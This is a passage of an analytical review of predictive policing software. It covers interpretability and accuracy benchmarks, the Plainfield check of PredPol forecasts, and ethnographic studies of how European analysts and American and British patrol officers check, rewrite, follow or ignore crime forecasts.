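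They considered a model interpretable if it has few elements, a person can work through the whole calculation, each part makes sense by itself, and users can understand the variables and act on them. Because of the last criterion, they left out lawyers' offices, which predict some crimes well but which no local programme could sensibly target. They limited the simplest models to ten elements, roughly the number an untrained person can keep in mind.

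The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen case with a crime a higher score than a randomly chosen case without one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The last column of the table shows the results when each model marks the tenth of cases it scores highest.

| Model | How it works | AUC, assault and homicide | AUC, burglary | Marked cases that had an assault or homicide |
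|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | Adds up a fitted curve for each variable | 0.86 | 0.84 | 36% |
| XGBoost | Combines 500 decision trees | 0.85 | 0.83 | 34% |
| Penalised regression | Adds up at most ten weighted variables | 0.84 | 0.82 | 30% |
| FasterRisk | Scorecard with whole-number points | 0.82 | 0.81 | 28% |
| SIRUS | Ten if-then rules taken from a random forest | 0.82 | 0.80 | 28% |
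| Kernel density | Heat map of past crime in and around the cell | 0.80 | 0.80 | 29% |
| Risk terrain model | Weights for types of place | 0.77 | 0.75 | 26% |
| Moving average | Past six months in the same cell | 0.64 | 0.66 | 17% |

Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is limited. This fits the AUC results for assault and homicide, where the best model is only four points ahead of SIRUS. The gap looks wider for a department that can patrol only a tenth of the city. Of the 716 test cases with an assault or homicide, 39 percent (about 280) fell in the tenth marked by the explainable boosting machine and 31 percent (about 220) in the tenth marked by SIRUS. That is about a fifth fewer for SIRUS, which a police chief might not consider a small loss.

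The most accurate model, the explainable boosting machine, was more interpretable than XGBoost, the only model that failed on all three structural criteria. The explainable boosting machine has too many parts to keep in mind, but a person can plot and inspect each of them. For every type of crime, XGBoost either came second in accuracy or tied for first.

The benchmark is a working paper about one city, and it doesn't include an ordinary random forest. It gives the proportions of training and test data but not how the data was divided. If the division was random, the models were trained partly on data from later months than the ones they predicted, which would make the task easier than real forecasting.

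The short models were also easy to misread. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana write that the share of residents born in the United States has the largest weight in the penalised regression, but in their table its weight is 0.07, compared with 0.31 for recent crime nearby. An analyst in a hurry could probably misread a list of eight numbers too, since two specialists did.

FasterRisk's scorecard is simpler still. A cell gets one point for having a car repair shop, for example, and five points for being cell number 766. Anyone can add up the points, but the cell number doesn't explain why that place is risky. The card also converts the total into a percentage, which is much too high. In the tenth of cases that FasterRisk marked, it put the risk at about 83 percent or more, but only 28 percent had an assault or homicide. This can happen when developers train a model on data with an artificially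 high share of crimes and don't convert the results back. CivicScape's developers, for instance, raised that share to 50 percent. The ranking can still be useful, but an officer who took the percentage literally would expect roughly three times as many of these crimes as occurred.

A reader can follow every step of a SIRUS rule and still misunderstand what it means. In the rules for Newark, assaults and homicides occurred in about 20 percent of cases where the median age was above a certain level and in 2 percent of those below it. Median earnings gave almost the same split, with more violence where earnings were higher, which few criminologists would expect. These variables probably reflect something besides age and earnings. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana spread census values over the grid according to area. This works for population counts, but if they did the same with medians, a low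 "median age" may only mean that the cell covers a small part of a large, thinly populated census area.

### Are good results enough?

Kaufmann's interviewees disagreed about whether officers need to understand forecasts. One argued that people don't have to know how an algorithm reached its result as long as the result is good. Another wanted the software to give reasons so that officers "can decide whether these reasons are relevant or not". A third said reasons would help officers solve problems on the scene and give better advice to a woman whose flat had been burgled. He added that hidden parameters make a pattern harder to question, so the software is less transparent than an officer's own way of deciding.

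The first view has some merit. If marked areas reliably have more burglaries, an officer can do useful work there without knowing why. But the officer cannot tell from patrolling whether the forecasts are good. In the worked example, nothing happens on 14 days out of 15 even though the model is correct, and an officer using a worthless model would notice much the same. Officers can rely on results alone only if someone compares thousands of forecasts with later crime reports.

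Reasons provide a different check, which an officer can carry out immediately. If the map gives "two burglaries in the past three days" as the reason for marking cell A, and the officer knows that colleagues arrested the burglar last night, the officer has good grounds to go elsewhere. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't account for police interrupting a series of crimes, so the officer would have information that the model lacks. The only reason given for cell B is that it has had many burglaries over the past year, which is harder to dispute and gives the officer less to work with.

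One of Kaufmann's interviewees described software that had selected the phases of the moon as a predictor. He knew of no research explaining this, though he suggested that a full moon makes it easier to see outside, and he stressed that using the moon as a predictor didn't mean that it explains crime. An officer can't question a reason like that or use it to advise a victim. The interviewees who wanted reasons therefore need ones that refer to things an officer can observe or find out, rather than just a list of influential variables.

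### What counts as a good forecast

Anyone who holds that good results are enough also needs an agreed way to measure them. Benbouzid found two standards in the dispute about Chicago. Marsan had noticed that burglaries in 2015 followed a different pattern from those in 2014. He said he would have asked the Chicago police what had changed, for example whether officers had altered how they counted. In his view, Mohler responded to such a problem by making the model more flexible, letting the background rate vary over time.

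Benbouzid calls Marsan's standard "accuracy", meaning that a model should match a coherent account of how the phenomenon works, and the developers' standard "precision", meaning better prediction scores. Statisticians use both words differently. PredPol's founders compared algorithms by plotting the share of crimes each captured against the number of cells it marked. On that test, a model that captures more crimes in the same number of cells is better, even if nobody knows why it works.

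He explains the difference by the consequences of a failed forecast. A false earthquake warning can lead to the needless evacuation of a city, and seismologists remember predicting an earthquake at Parkfield, California, for 1988 that did not come until 2004. A false crime forecast sends a patrol car down a quiet street. Sean Malinowski, a Los Angeles police captain who co-authored the field trials, told Benbouzid that if honestly done, "there are no bad predictions in crime control". This may well explain why police departments accepted forecasts that a seismologist would not have published. But the comparison leaves out the harm to people whom officers stop in a wrongly marked box.

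Even among prediction scores, the choice of measure can change the result. Criminologists often use the Predictive Accuracy Index, which divides the share of crimes in the marked areas by the share of the area marked. If 10 percent of a city contains 40 percent of its crimes, the index is 4. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana show that the index usually rises when a model marks fewer places, because the few worst places are also the easiest to identify. In the same city, the same explainable boosting machine scored 2.57 for assault and homicide when they chose a threshold that balanced both types of error, and 3.92 when they marked only the top tenth of places. Burglary risk was high in the quarters that SKALA marked during its pilot phase because it marked only about 1.5 percent of all quarters. The risk would probably have been lower if the police had marked a tenth.

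### The Plainfield check

The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compares 23,760 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes reported there between 25 February and 18 December 2018. The forecasts came from PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. Each one specified a type of crime, a shift of almost 12 hours and a box about 500 feet wide.

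Plainfield officials explained that the town recorded so few responses to its forecasts because the police department rarely or never used them to direct patrols, though it had bought the software and supplied it with data. If an officer turned up in a marked box, they said, it was a coincidence. This made Plainfield a good place to test the forecasts' accuracy, because where officers do follow forecasts, a night without a burglary can mean either that the forecast was wrong or that the patrol deterred the burglar. The Markup left out the 129 forecasts that coincided with a patrol and used slightly larger boxes than the company's, so that doubtful cases would count in the company's favour.

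Of 5,722 forecasts of robbery or aggravated assault, 32 matched a reported crime, a success rate of 0.6 percent. For about 10,000 burglary forecasts, the rate was 0.1 percent. Both rates are well below the 7 percent in the worked example. The forecasts matched 34 of the 336 reported crimes of the types the software forecast, or 10 percent. If any type of crime in the right place and shift counted as a success, 18 percent of the forecasts succeeded. Some matches may be missing, because victims don't report every crime and Plainfield's records list only the most serious offence in each incident.

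The Markup judged the forecasts to be slightly better than throwing darts at a map. The success rates alone can't show this, because any forecast of a rare event in a small box will usually fail. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so by a rough calculation the boxes for robbery and assault took up about 2 percent of the town's area and hours. They contained 20 of the 139 crimes of that type, or 14 percent, which is about seven times the share expected by chance. The burglary boxes took up nearly 4 percent and contained 8 of 116 burglaries, or 7 percent, which is less than twice the share expected by chance. With so few crimes, both ratios are uncertain, but The Markup's verdict seems fair for burglary and too harsh for robbery and assault.

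Any officer who knows the town will do better than chance, though. The Markup cites a study of Seattle in which half of all reported crime over 14 years occurred on 4.5 percent of the blocks. It is more useful to compare the software with what the police would have done without it, as Mohler and colleagues did in Kent and in the Southwest division of Los Angeles. An analyst and the algorithm each chose 20 boxes per shift, and the researchers counted the crimes in boxes that officers had not received. The algorithm captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analyst. That is a substantial advantage, but the comparison used only one analyst in each place, and Mohler and his co-author Jeffrey Brantingham were shareholders in PredPol.

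Officers may also care more about whether they learn anything new from a map than about how many crimes it captures. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that her officers routinely questioned the software's method, and that many believed their own training and experience led them to similar predictions. Her department later stopped using it. Geolitica, which made the software, planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers, told The Markup that it had not been interested in the prediction model's source code and had not bought it.

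## How analysts check, change and pass on forecasts

In several European police forces, an analyst sees the forecast before the people who might act on it. The analyst checks it against local police knowledge and decides whether to keep, change or drop it. The analyst then makes a recommendation to a commander or patrol team. A model's accuracy figures therefore don't necessarily apply to the advice officers hear at a briefing.

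### Reviewing alerts one at a time

*Criminal Futures* (2021), Egbert and Leese's book based on their fieldwork, describes a Monday morning at a Swiss police station in the summer of 2016. An officer loads the weekend's residential burglaries from across the city into PRECOBS, which produces alerts for areas where it estimates a higher risk of another burglary within 72 hours. He then checks the data behind each alert. One burglary looks like the result of relationship troubles rather than the work of a professional, so he drops that alert. He writes a short memo for each of the others, with a colour-coded map and recommended measures. He sends the memos to central planning and operations, which forwards them to local stations.

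One interviewee told Egbert and Leese that fully automating the forecasting process would be technically easy but made no sense. In every department they studied, the process stopped until a person approved the result, partly because the police did not trust their own data. The PRECOBS software helps with this check by marking missing values in yellow, details that suggest a repeat offence in blue, and details that would normally rule out an alert in magenta.

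Analysts can manage this kind of review because each alert stems from a recent burglary. The analyst, whom Egbert and Leese call the operator, can read the report, fill in what is missing and give a reason that a colleague could check. One interviewee mentioned a flat that had been vacant for four weeks, where the intruder might have needed a place to stay. Another said that the values the software searches "never give you the entire story".

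Looking for a story behind a burglary is also risky, because many burglaries probably have some detail that makes them look like a one-off. An operator who drops an alert for that reason may never learn that the alert was right. The review is meant to hold back wrong alerts, but it can't catch streets that the program overlooked, because those don't come up for review.

### The Dutch intelligence officers

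Dutch analysts ended up changing far more. An ethnography, or long study by direct observation, followed the use of the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) for 31 months, from October 2016 to April 2019. *Hotspots and blind spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018) covers the first 23 months, and Waardenburg's doctoral thesis, *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (2021), covers the whole period. A journal article, *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, reports the same study.

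Waardenburg spent 565 hours observing intelligence officers in a department of about 15 full-time employees at a police station in a large Dutch city. In the second year she was there roughly three days a week, usually at the next desk, writing down how they used CAS and how they decided what to tell police managers. She also attended briefings and management meetings and conducted 33 formal interviews. The officers gave her access to the CAS screens, and she eventually taught new colleagues how to use the system. Few researchers observe this work so closely, but her study mainly covers one department, and she had almost become a member of it.

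Before CAS, these employees were called information officers. They searched police databases on request, and one of them described the department as a "shelter" for officers with back problems or illnesses. Evaluators from the Dutch police academy, who followed a trial of CAS in five cities, suggested a larger role in which they would update forecasts for local changes, such as the capture of a burglar, add details such as how the crime is usually committed, and work out why the crime was likely in that area. The data scientists who built CAS assumed that maps and police databases would be enough for this.

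The officers' first task was to turn the maps into a weekly list for police managers, who rarely looked at the maps. CAS coloured squares of 125 by 125 metres for each four-hour period. With 42 periods in a week and four types of crime, an officer had to select a period from a menu 168 times. The officer typed the type of crime, day, hours and neighbourhood of each forecast into a Word document. The officers were afraid of leaving out a forecast that later proved right, so they listed everything, on average 28 periods and 56 locations. Managers found the list too long and too vague to use.

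The officers then tried to find out what explained the forecasts. They asked the data scientists for a tool that would show how CAS produced each one, but received a list of the variables instead. They had more success when they printed out forecasts and asked patrol officers what was going on in a neighbourhood, what kinds of locks and houses it had, and whether the street lighting was good. Managers told them to be brief and to add possible suspects.

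The officers cut the list to five periods and two locations. They added notes such as "mainly student houses" or "outdated locks", and sometimes the name of someone who had been criminally active in the area. They deleted forecasts that made no sense to them, including burglary forecasts for places with no burglary in the previous week.

The last rule, deleting every square without a burglary in the past week, may have changed the forecasts more than the officers realised. CAS used three years of records for each square, but the deletions bring the result close to a near-repeat rule. They would have removed cell B in the earlier example, which had the higher risk although nothing had happened there recently.

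Finally, the officers replaced the forecasts with past patterns and their own judgment. The patterns came from an Excel-based tool that their local IT desk had built for storing and coding police reports. The tool made no predictions. At first, after deciding where the problem was, the officers sometimes checked whether the CAS forecasts matched. Later, an officer whom Waardenburg calls Wendy said that they no longer referred to CAS at all. Their advice shrank to one slide without sources, such as one recommending alcohol and drug tests for road users on weekend nights at certain locations.

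The managers didn't know about the change. The head of the intelligence department told his staff to "keep these choices away from police management", who only needed a clear recommendation. The managers had given him reason to think so by checking their phones while the officers explained the slides, and then usually following the advice.

### Was the model really impossible to understand?

Waardenburg attributes the officers' growing influence to the opacity of learning algorithms. She argues that nobody can translate a forecast without understanding how it was produced, so the officers eventually replaced it with their own judgment. The data scientists encouraged the view that the algorithms were opaque by claiming that the mathematics was probably beyond human reasoning.

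That is hard to accept for the model they actually used. CAS relied on logistic regression, which in this case has the form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₇x₄₇

Here *p* is the probability of a crime in a square over the next two weeks, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. Each *x* is one of 47 facts about the square, such as the average house price or the number of burglaries in the past two weeks. Each *b* is the weight the software fitted to that fact, and b₀ is a constant. To see why a square turned red, the data scientists could have subtracted the average from each of its values and multiplied the difference by the weight. Sorting the results would have produced the three most important variables for that square, which Wendy had asked for.

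A list of the top three variables could mislead, because some of the variables overlap. The number of male inhabitants, the number of female inhabitants and the number of addresses usually rise together, and a regression can divide the weight among them almost arbitrarily. This matters less for an officer called Fred, who only wanted to know whether a forecast came mainly from past crime or from the characteristics of the residents. If it came mainly from past crime, he would recommend that officers drive around the area. If it came mainly from the residents' characteristics, he would recommend that officers warn them to protect their homes.

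Two sums would have answered him, one for the 28 crime variables and one for the 19 population variables. Suppose the crime variables raise the left-hand side of the formula by 1.2 compared with an average square, and the population variables raise it by 0.3. The first multiplies the odds of a crime by about 3.3 and the second by about 1.35, so this forecast comes mostly from past crime. (It still wouldn't tell Fred what caused the crimes.)

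How the police were organised seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the mathematics. Waardenburg acknowledges that CAS was a fairly simple system and that the separation between departments hindered contact. The data scientists worked in another building, met the intelligence officers about twice a year and rarely spoke to police managers. When the officers reported that CAS forecast car burglaries where cars were not permitted, a data scientist replied that it "really was a parking area". An explanation tool, such as the one Beer and colleagues tried out with German analysts, might have kept the forecasts in use for longer, but it would not have settled whether the spot was a parking area.

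### How doubts disappear before the briefing

In June 2018, Waardenburg and her colleagues observed an intelligence officer, Louisa, working with a CAS forecast of a high level of nuisance during one shift. CAS calculates a probability, but its map shows only a colour, so Louisa could not see the calculation behind the forecast. She considered the forecast important, searched the police databases for a suspect who might be connected with it, and added him to the slide by hand.

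The slide showed a statistical estimate next to the result of Louisa's own search. Waardenburg and colleagues point out that additions like this looked like part of the algorithm's output. Other doubts in the department were also left off such slides. Joey, another intelligence officer, said he no longer trusted CAS on nuisance.

At the briefing, a couple of officers objected that this man was a much "tougher guy" and that watching him merely for nuisance was ridiculous. The commander replied that the information came from the intelligence department, so there would surely be a reasonable link. The officers accepted this, and the briefing moved on.

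Organisation researchers call this uncertainty absorption: people pass on a conclusion without the incomplete evidence behind it. The commander had less information about the forecast than Louisa did, and Louisa had less than the data scientists, yet he defended the link with more confidence than anyone else had expressed. The slide gave him no other support for it, so he relied on the department's reputation.

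Some uncertainty absorption is unavoidable. A patrol team can't work through 56 locations and the reasons for each, and managers had ignored the complete list. But the officers at this briefing had relevant knowledge about the suspect, and the commander dismissed it in favour of evidence he had not seen. A line on the slide explaining that Louisa had added the name herself, and why, would have given the officers her reasoning to argue with.

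The example also shows a forecast about a place leading to suspicion of a particular man. The Dutch police had kept data about individuals out of CAS to prevent profiling. Managers then asked for names, and the lead data scientist also wanted intelligence officers to suggest who might commit a predicted burglary. Keeping personal data out of a model offers limited protection against profiling if analysts can add names to its forecasts.

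### Berlin's cage and Amsterdam's colleague

The Dutch officers could rewrite forecasts because their organisation allowed it, which not all organisations do. Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels (2021) compared KrimPro, the Berlin police's forecasting system, with CAS in Amsterdam, using policy documents and interviews at several levels of each force. They deliberately chose similar technology in different organisations. Université Laval's *L’algorithmisation au sein des organisations publiques*, a French summary of their article, gives the main results.

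KrimPro divides Berlin into about 4,500 squares of 400 by 400 metres and estimates the risk of burglary in each one every day. A high-risk classification lasts three days. A central staff department sends colour-coded maps to the local police as PDF files. Local employees had received no training in the system and saw it as a black box, but they felt strong pressure to follow it, and managers monitored whether they did. Meijer and his co-authors call this an "algorithmic cage", because the system strengthens existing control.

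In Amsterdam, intelligence specialists used CAS to prepare weekly reports and daily briefings, but most of the organisation never saw the system. The police had a policy on how to use it and insisted that the specialists add their own knowledge to its results. They expected the specialists to use CAS but, unlike the Berlin police, did not monitor whether they did. Most of those interviewed thought it could help them, though a minority of the specialists saw no added value. Meijer and his co-authors call CAS an "algorithmic colleague" because it supports professional judgment.

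They attribute the contrast to differences in the organisations' norms about using forecasts and ideas about good policing. In Berlin, an organisation gained legitimacy by being rational and using algorithms to become more so. In Amsterdam, legitimacy depended on the quality of professional work, and the software was one more tool for professionals. Lorenz, Meijer and Schuppan (2021), in *The algocracy as a new ideal type for government organizations*, likewise found that KrimPro shaped professional assessments in Berlin and centralised control. *The Organization in the Loop*, a book chapter on forecasting in Germany, argues more generally that organisations both enable and restrict what people can do with algorithms.

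The comparison shows that similar software can lead to different working practices. It is weaker evidence about the causes, because it covers only two cities and their systems are not identical. A Berlin square covers about ten times the area of a Dutch one, so even a patrol under orders has more choice of where to go within it. CAS lets users select types of crime, so someone almost has to decide which ones matter, whereas Berlin users receive a finished map. These features may explain part of the difference in working practices, though the police forces also chose the features.

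The word "colleague" may also become less fitting over time. In the city that Waardenburg studied, where officers had similar freedom, they eventually stopped using the algorithm's forecasts and didn't tell their managers. Berlin's arrangement makes this less likely, but it also gives employees less room to act on what they know, such as that the police have just arrested the burglar.

### Do the changes make forecasts better?

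Analysts have the strongest case for changing a forecast when they know something the records do not yet show, such as that a burglar was arrested last night or that a housing association has just replaced every lock in the street.

If old locks have been easy to force for years, burglars have probably taken advantage of them for years, so the record of past burglaries already includes the effect. Outdated locks may explain a forecast and suggest what to do about it, but an analyst who raises the risk further because of them counts their effect twice. Much of what the Dutch officers added, such as student housing or a rehabilitation centre for ex-convicts nearby, is similarly long-standing information.

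Analysts can also find faults in the calculation. The intelligence officers wondered why CAS so often forecast burglaries in the morning, so they looked at the reports. A family that is out all day can say only that the burglary happened between 08:00 and 18:00. The officers concluded that CAS counted such a burglary at the starting time, which would put all of it in the 08:00 to 12:00 period. Spreading it evenly over the ten hours would put 40 percent in that period, 40 percent in the next and 20 percent in the one after. The data scientists insisted that their method was the only scientifically proven one, but the officers had the better argument if they had understood the method correctly. The officers' own tool used a weighted average of the time windows instead.

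Analysts also changed forecasts to keep officers interested rather than to improve accuracy. In November 2017, Louisa had to choose between two locations that CAS regularly marked for burglary and two that had never appeared before. She and a colleague, Ben, chose the new ones because they thought police officers would get bored if the locations stayed the same. This could be sensible if officers already patrolled the familiar places and would otherwise ignore the advice. But someone hearing the choice at a briefing would assume that the new locations had the highest risk, when the regular ones may well have been riskier.

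When nobody records such choices, the police can't learn from the results. Burglaries in the station's area fell by 47 percent in a year, and the station won a national award for the largest reduction. Managers gave much of the credit to the learning algorithm. By then, the intelligence officers were deleting most of its forecasts and adding their own information. Waardenburg also mentions that burglars may have moved to cybercrime. Even if the advice did help, nobody could tell whether the improvement came from CAS, the officers' edits or both. It would be just as hard to assign responsibility for a failure, for example if the man on Louisa's slide complained and asked who had connected him with the forecast.

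Waardenburg's observations and interviews show how the officers changed the forecasts, but not whether those changes improved accuracy. The field trials by Mohler and colleagues don't show this either, because the analyst and the algorithm worked separately. An analyst who edits a forecast has both the model's information and local knowledge, so the result could be more accurate than a forecast made by either alone, but the analyst could also remove correct predictions.

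To find out whether an analyst's changes make a forecast more accurate, a department would have to save the software's original list and compare both versions with later crime reports. Because patrols might prevent burglaries in the areas the analyst kept, the department would also have to withhold extra patrols from a few randomly chosen areas on each list. The Dutch slides alone would not be enough for this test, because they gave neither the source of the advice nor the forecasts that officers had left out.

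## How patrol officers use, ignore or adapt forecasts

The forecasts that patrol officers receive often contain only a place and a time. In 2015, officers in Philadelphia received a map of three squares, each 500 feet wide, for an eight-hour shift. The map gave no reason for any of them. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) describes a large, unnamed American city where PredPol marked 24 boxes per district for each shift. The department told patrols to visit the boxes between calls and to work there as they normally would. The report for the day shift was labelled "All Crimes", so an officer in a box couldn't tell whether to look out for a robber or a car thief.

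Officers respond to forecast maps in roughly four ways: they follow them, go through the motions of following them, adapt the assignment to their own purposes, or ignore them. The same officer may do more than one of these in a single shift.

### Following the map

Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher, in *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer’s craft*, report what officers said and did during a randomised experiment in Philadelphia. It had two three-month phases, the first on property crime in the summer of 2015 and the second on violent crime the following winter. For each phase, the researchers randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. The control districts carried on as usual without the forecasts. In the "awareness" districts, officers heard at roll call which squares the software had flagged, and supervisors asked them to concentrate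 there when they could. Districts in the other two groups did the same but also set aside one car for the squares. The car was marked in one group and unmarked in the other, where the officers were often in plain clothes.

The forecasts came from HunchLab, which builds hundreds of decision trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the previous ones. Eight researchers rode in the back of the dedicated cars for 101 randomly chosen shifts. Every 15 minutes they noted what the car was mainly doing, and they wrote down what officers and supervisors said about the project. Two researchers then sorted these notes by theme. The officers knew they were being watched. Only 22 of the 101 shifts were in the violent-crime phase, so the study is more informative about property crime.

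The officers in the dedicated cars had instructions to stay in the squares as much as possible, but they could not stay there continuously. A square was not much bigger than a city block, and many streets were one-way, so an officer had to leave the square to drive through it again. The researchers therefore included the squares next to the marked ones when they counted crimes.

Staying near the squares also conflicted with officers' obligations to their colleagues. The department received no extra staff or vehicles for the experiment, so assigning a car to the squares left one fewer to answer emergency calls. One officer gave the ten jobs he still had waiting as a reason he wouldn't patrol the grid. On another shift, officers swore about the project each time they heard a call on the radio that they believed they could not take.

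Some of this anger came from a misunderstanding. The rules allowed the dedicated cars to back up other officers who asked for help, but early in the experiment many officers did not know this, even though the department had briefed commanders, sent written instructions to each district and made two training videos. The rest of the anger came from a real conflict, because a car can't patrol a quiet street and respond to a fight across the district at the same time.

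### Going through the motions

An officer who resents a forecast can appear to comply with it without actually following it. *The 'uberization of policing'?* (Sandhu and Fussey, 2020) describes this, drawing on interviews in 2017 and 2019 with 40 members of four large British police organisations, including frontline officers, investigators, data analysts, software developers and people who wrote police strategy. Many officers described what they intended to do with forecasts, which is weaker evidence than observations of what officers did, such as those the researchers in Philadelphia made.

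One chief inspector was developing an app that would send officers to a hotspot and give them a task there, such as patrolling on foot for 20 minutes. He called this the "uberization of policing", after the taxi app that directs drivers to passengers. He said officers like to drive on fast main roads towards the city centre and so miss the hotspots in side streets, an old problem he wanted the app to solve.

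He and a software developer expected officers to resist and proposed turning the work into a game. An officer would score a point for arriving at a hotspot and another for completing a task, such as visiting a shop with a history of robberies. The force could publish the scores, and superiors could praise the top scorers.

Some officers who had already heard of this plan said they would switch the software on but rarely follow its guidance. Others said they would turn it off. A scoring system could make the first response more common, because it rewards whatever the app can record. An officer could drive into a marked street, collect the point and leave, and the app would count this as compliance even if the visit was too short to deter anyone.

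### Adapting the assignment

The marked squares in Philadelphia were usually quiet. Ratcliffe and colleagues knew of no officer who came across a crime of the predicted type in progress. This left officers with spare time. One officer who had worked in her district for years was surprised at how many streets she had never patrolled before she followed the map. Others used the time to talk to residents more than they usually could, which they regarded as gathering intelligence.

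A forecasting model uses general patterns and may treat two corners as alike because both have a bus stop and a late-night takeaway. An experienced officer may know who waits at each stop and when. Ratcliffe and colleagues describe knowing such things as part of the officer's craft, the knowledge, skill and judgment that officers acquire on the job. Officers can learn these details while patrolling a forecast square, so the forecast can be useful to them even if nothing happens there.

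Residents might see the same patrol differently. One evening in December, two officers patrolled squares the software had marked for violent crime. They found a woman begging outside a shop, recorded her identity card for a pedestrian stop form and told her to move along. Later they told a group of children playing in a dark street to go indoors because of a curfew. The observer wrote that some people could see this as harassment, but that the children might have been hit by a car or a stray bullet if they had stayed outside.

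Neither encounter was related to the shootings and robberies in the forecast. HunchLab did not predict begging in this phase, so the stop form would probably not have made that square look more violent. But the form still left a police record about a woman who might not have met an officer that night without the forecast.

### Reasons to ignore a forecast

Many officers in Philadelphia thought the forecasts were wrong. One complained that a square had disappeared from the map within two days and a homicide had then happened there. Two others said the software had not moved a square after a homicide a block outside it. They expected retaliation nearby, an expectation that research on shootings supports. They also could not see why the software kept sending them to roughly the same places night after night when nothing had happened there.

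*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to take the first complaint seriously. The software chose squares with a slight random element because officers in another city had found it boring to return to the same location. The researchers also required exactly three squares per district, regardless of how much crime it had. Both decisions made the forecasts less accurate. A square could therefore disappear from the map even though its estimated risk had not changed, and an officer who saw no sense in this may have been right.

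A second group of officers rejected the idea. "No computer algorithm can interpret real life," one said. Yet officers accepted the department's crime maps, which used the same police data, and a supervisor invited the researchers to look at those maps to see "where crime really happens". Ratcliffe and colleagues suggest that officers could draw their own conclusions from a map of past crimes, whereas HunchLab's squares came with an order to go there. If so, officers objected partly to being told where to go. Several asked for a say in where the squares should go, and giving them one would have met that objection without replacing the software.

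British officers more often complained that forecasts were obvious. The head of a digital policing unit told Sandhu and Fussey that software had predicted shop theft in shopping centres. A detective inspector made a similar complaint about a domestic violence tool, because her team already knew the households concerned. Another domestic violence specialist felt disrespected by the idea that a machine would replace his expertise.

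Officers who find a forecast obvious agree with it, but their agreement may not independently confirm that it is accurate. Officers learn where crime happens partly by patrolling, and the software learns from the records that patrols and victims' calls produce. If police have neglected a street for years, both the officers and the software may overlook it for that reason.

Several of the officers doubted the data behind the forecasts. One with experience in analytics said that police data reflects how officers categorise crime rather than what crime occurs. Another said that forecasts based on stop-and-search records would point to young black men, because the police stop them disproportionately. A third described the feedback loop as "hotspots get hotter". Some saw these doubts as a reason to rely on their own discretion instead of the forecasts.

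Giving officers more discretion is a reasonable response to a wrongly coded burglary, which an officer may be able to spot. It's a much less convincing response to racial bias, because officers' use of discretion biased the stop-and-search records. Sandhu and Fussey note that police forces had wanted forecasts to reduce the influence of officers' biases, but officers now wanted more discretion to correct the biases of forecasts.

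A whole force can also stop using a forecasting tool. Kent Police, which ran one of the best-known British trials of PredPol, did not renew its licence.

### Which patrols reduced crime?

The Philadelphia experiment compared different police responses to the same kind of forecast. The table gives the results Ratcliffe and colleagues report for each type of patrol, compared with the control districts. The entry on violent crime in awareness districts comes from CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime programmes.

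| Response to the forecast | Property crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Officers hear about the squares at roll call | No clear effect | Significant increase |
| As above, plus a dedicated marked car | 31% lower, and 40% lower in the next eight hours | No clear reduction |
| As above, plus a dedicated unmarked car | No clear effect | No clear reduction |

The marked car is the only response that seems to have worked. Unmarked cars had the same instructions but did not have the same effect, so the visible presence of police probably mattered more than the chance of catching someone. The increase in violent crime is harder to explain and may be due to chance, since the five control districts together had only 24 violent crimes in their forecast areas during the whole phase.

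The numbers for property crime are small too. The control districts had 68 property crimes in and next to the marked squares over 90 days. If the districts with marked cars would otherwise have had as many, a 31 percent reduction means 21 fewer crimes, or roughly one fewer per district every three weeks. Neither the officers in those cars nor their colleagues waiting for backup could have noticed that the patrols were working.

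CrimeSolutions concludes that, on balance, the experiment did not have its intended effects. That is a fair verdict on the whole programme, because only one of six combinations of patrol and crime type showed a benefit, and that one may have arisen by chance. But the failure of roll-call announcements is not a reason for a police chief who wants to reduce burglary to treat the marked cars as a failure too.

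### When a trial finds no effect

The roll-call result may mean that officers visited the squares without affecting crime, or that they were too busy to go. Philadelphia's police cars had no tracking devices at the time, and the observers rode only in the dedicated cars, so nobody knows how often officers in the awareness districts went to the squares. Even for the dedicated cars, the researchers had to estimate compliance from a sample of 79 of roughly 900 shifts in the property-crime phase and about 2 percent of shifts in the violent-crime phase.

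If officers skip most of the patrols in a trial, researchers can miss an effect that the full set would have had. Suppose a police force expects 70 burglaries in its marked areas during a trial, and patrols there would prevent 30 percent of them. If officers carry out every patrol, there will be 21 fewer burglaries. If they carry out one in five, there will be about four fewer. A count of around 70 typically varies by about eight from chance alone (the square root of 70), so a drop of four would be hard to distinguish from chance. The researchers would report no significant effect, just as they would if officers had carried out every patrol and the patrols had made no difference.

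Ratcliffe and colleagues compared districts by the response each was assigned, regardless of what officers actually did. This intention-to-treat analysis estimates the effect of adopting the policy with a department's existing officers and workload, which is what a police chief would want to know. A software developer can't use it to determine whether the forecasts were good.

RAND evaluated a 2012 trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, in which three police districts received maps of blocks with a higher predicted risk of property crime and overtime pay for operations there. Three control districts also received overtime pay, but used it in places where property crimes had recently occurred. RAND found no significant difference in property crime between the two groups.

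According to the National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment, Final Report* (2014), all treatment districts adhered to the prediction model as planned. The same summary lists failed implementation among the possible reasons for the result, since a district can use the right map and still not carry out the policing that was supposed to follow. The department chose its tactics in monthly planning meetings, according to *Evaluation of the Shreveport, Louisiana Predictive Policing Programs, 2011-2012*, the archived data from the trial. RAND reports that at this stage the department had trouble recruiting officers for the operations, and that it was hard to coordinate a single model for what they should do.

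RAND recorded how many hours officers spent on the operations, but the hours don't show whether officers were in the marked blocks or in the next street. The National Institute of Justice recommends that future trials test whether forecast maps and hotspot maps lead officers to patrol in different places. If the two maps in Shreveport largely overlapped, both groups did much the same thing, and there would have been no difference between them even if officers had followed the maps perfectly.

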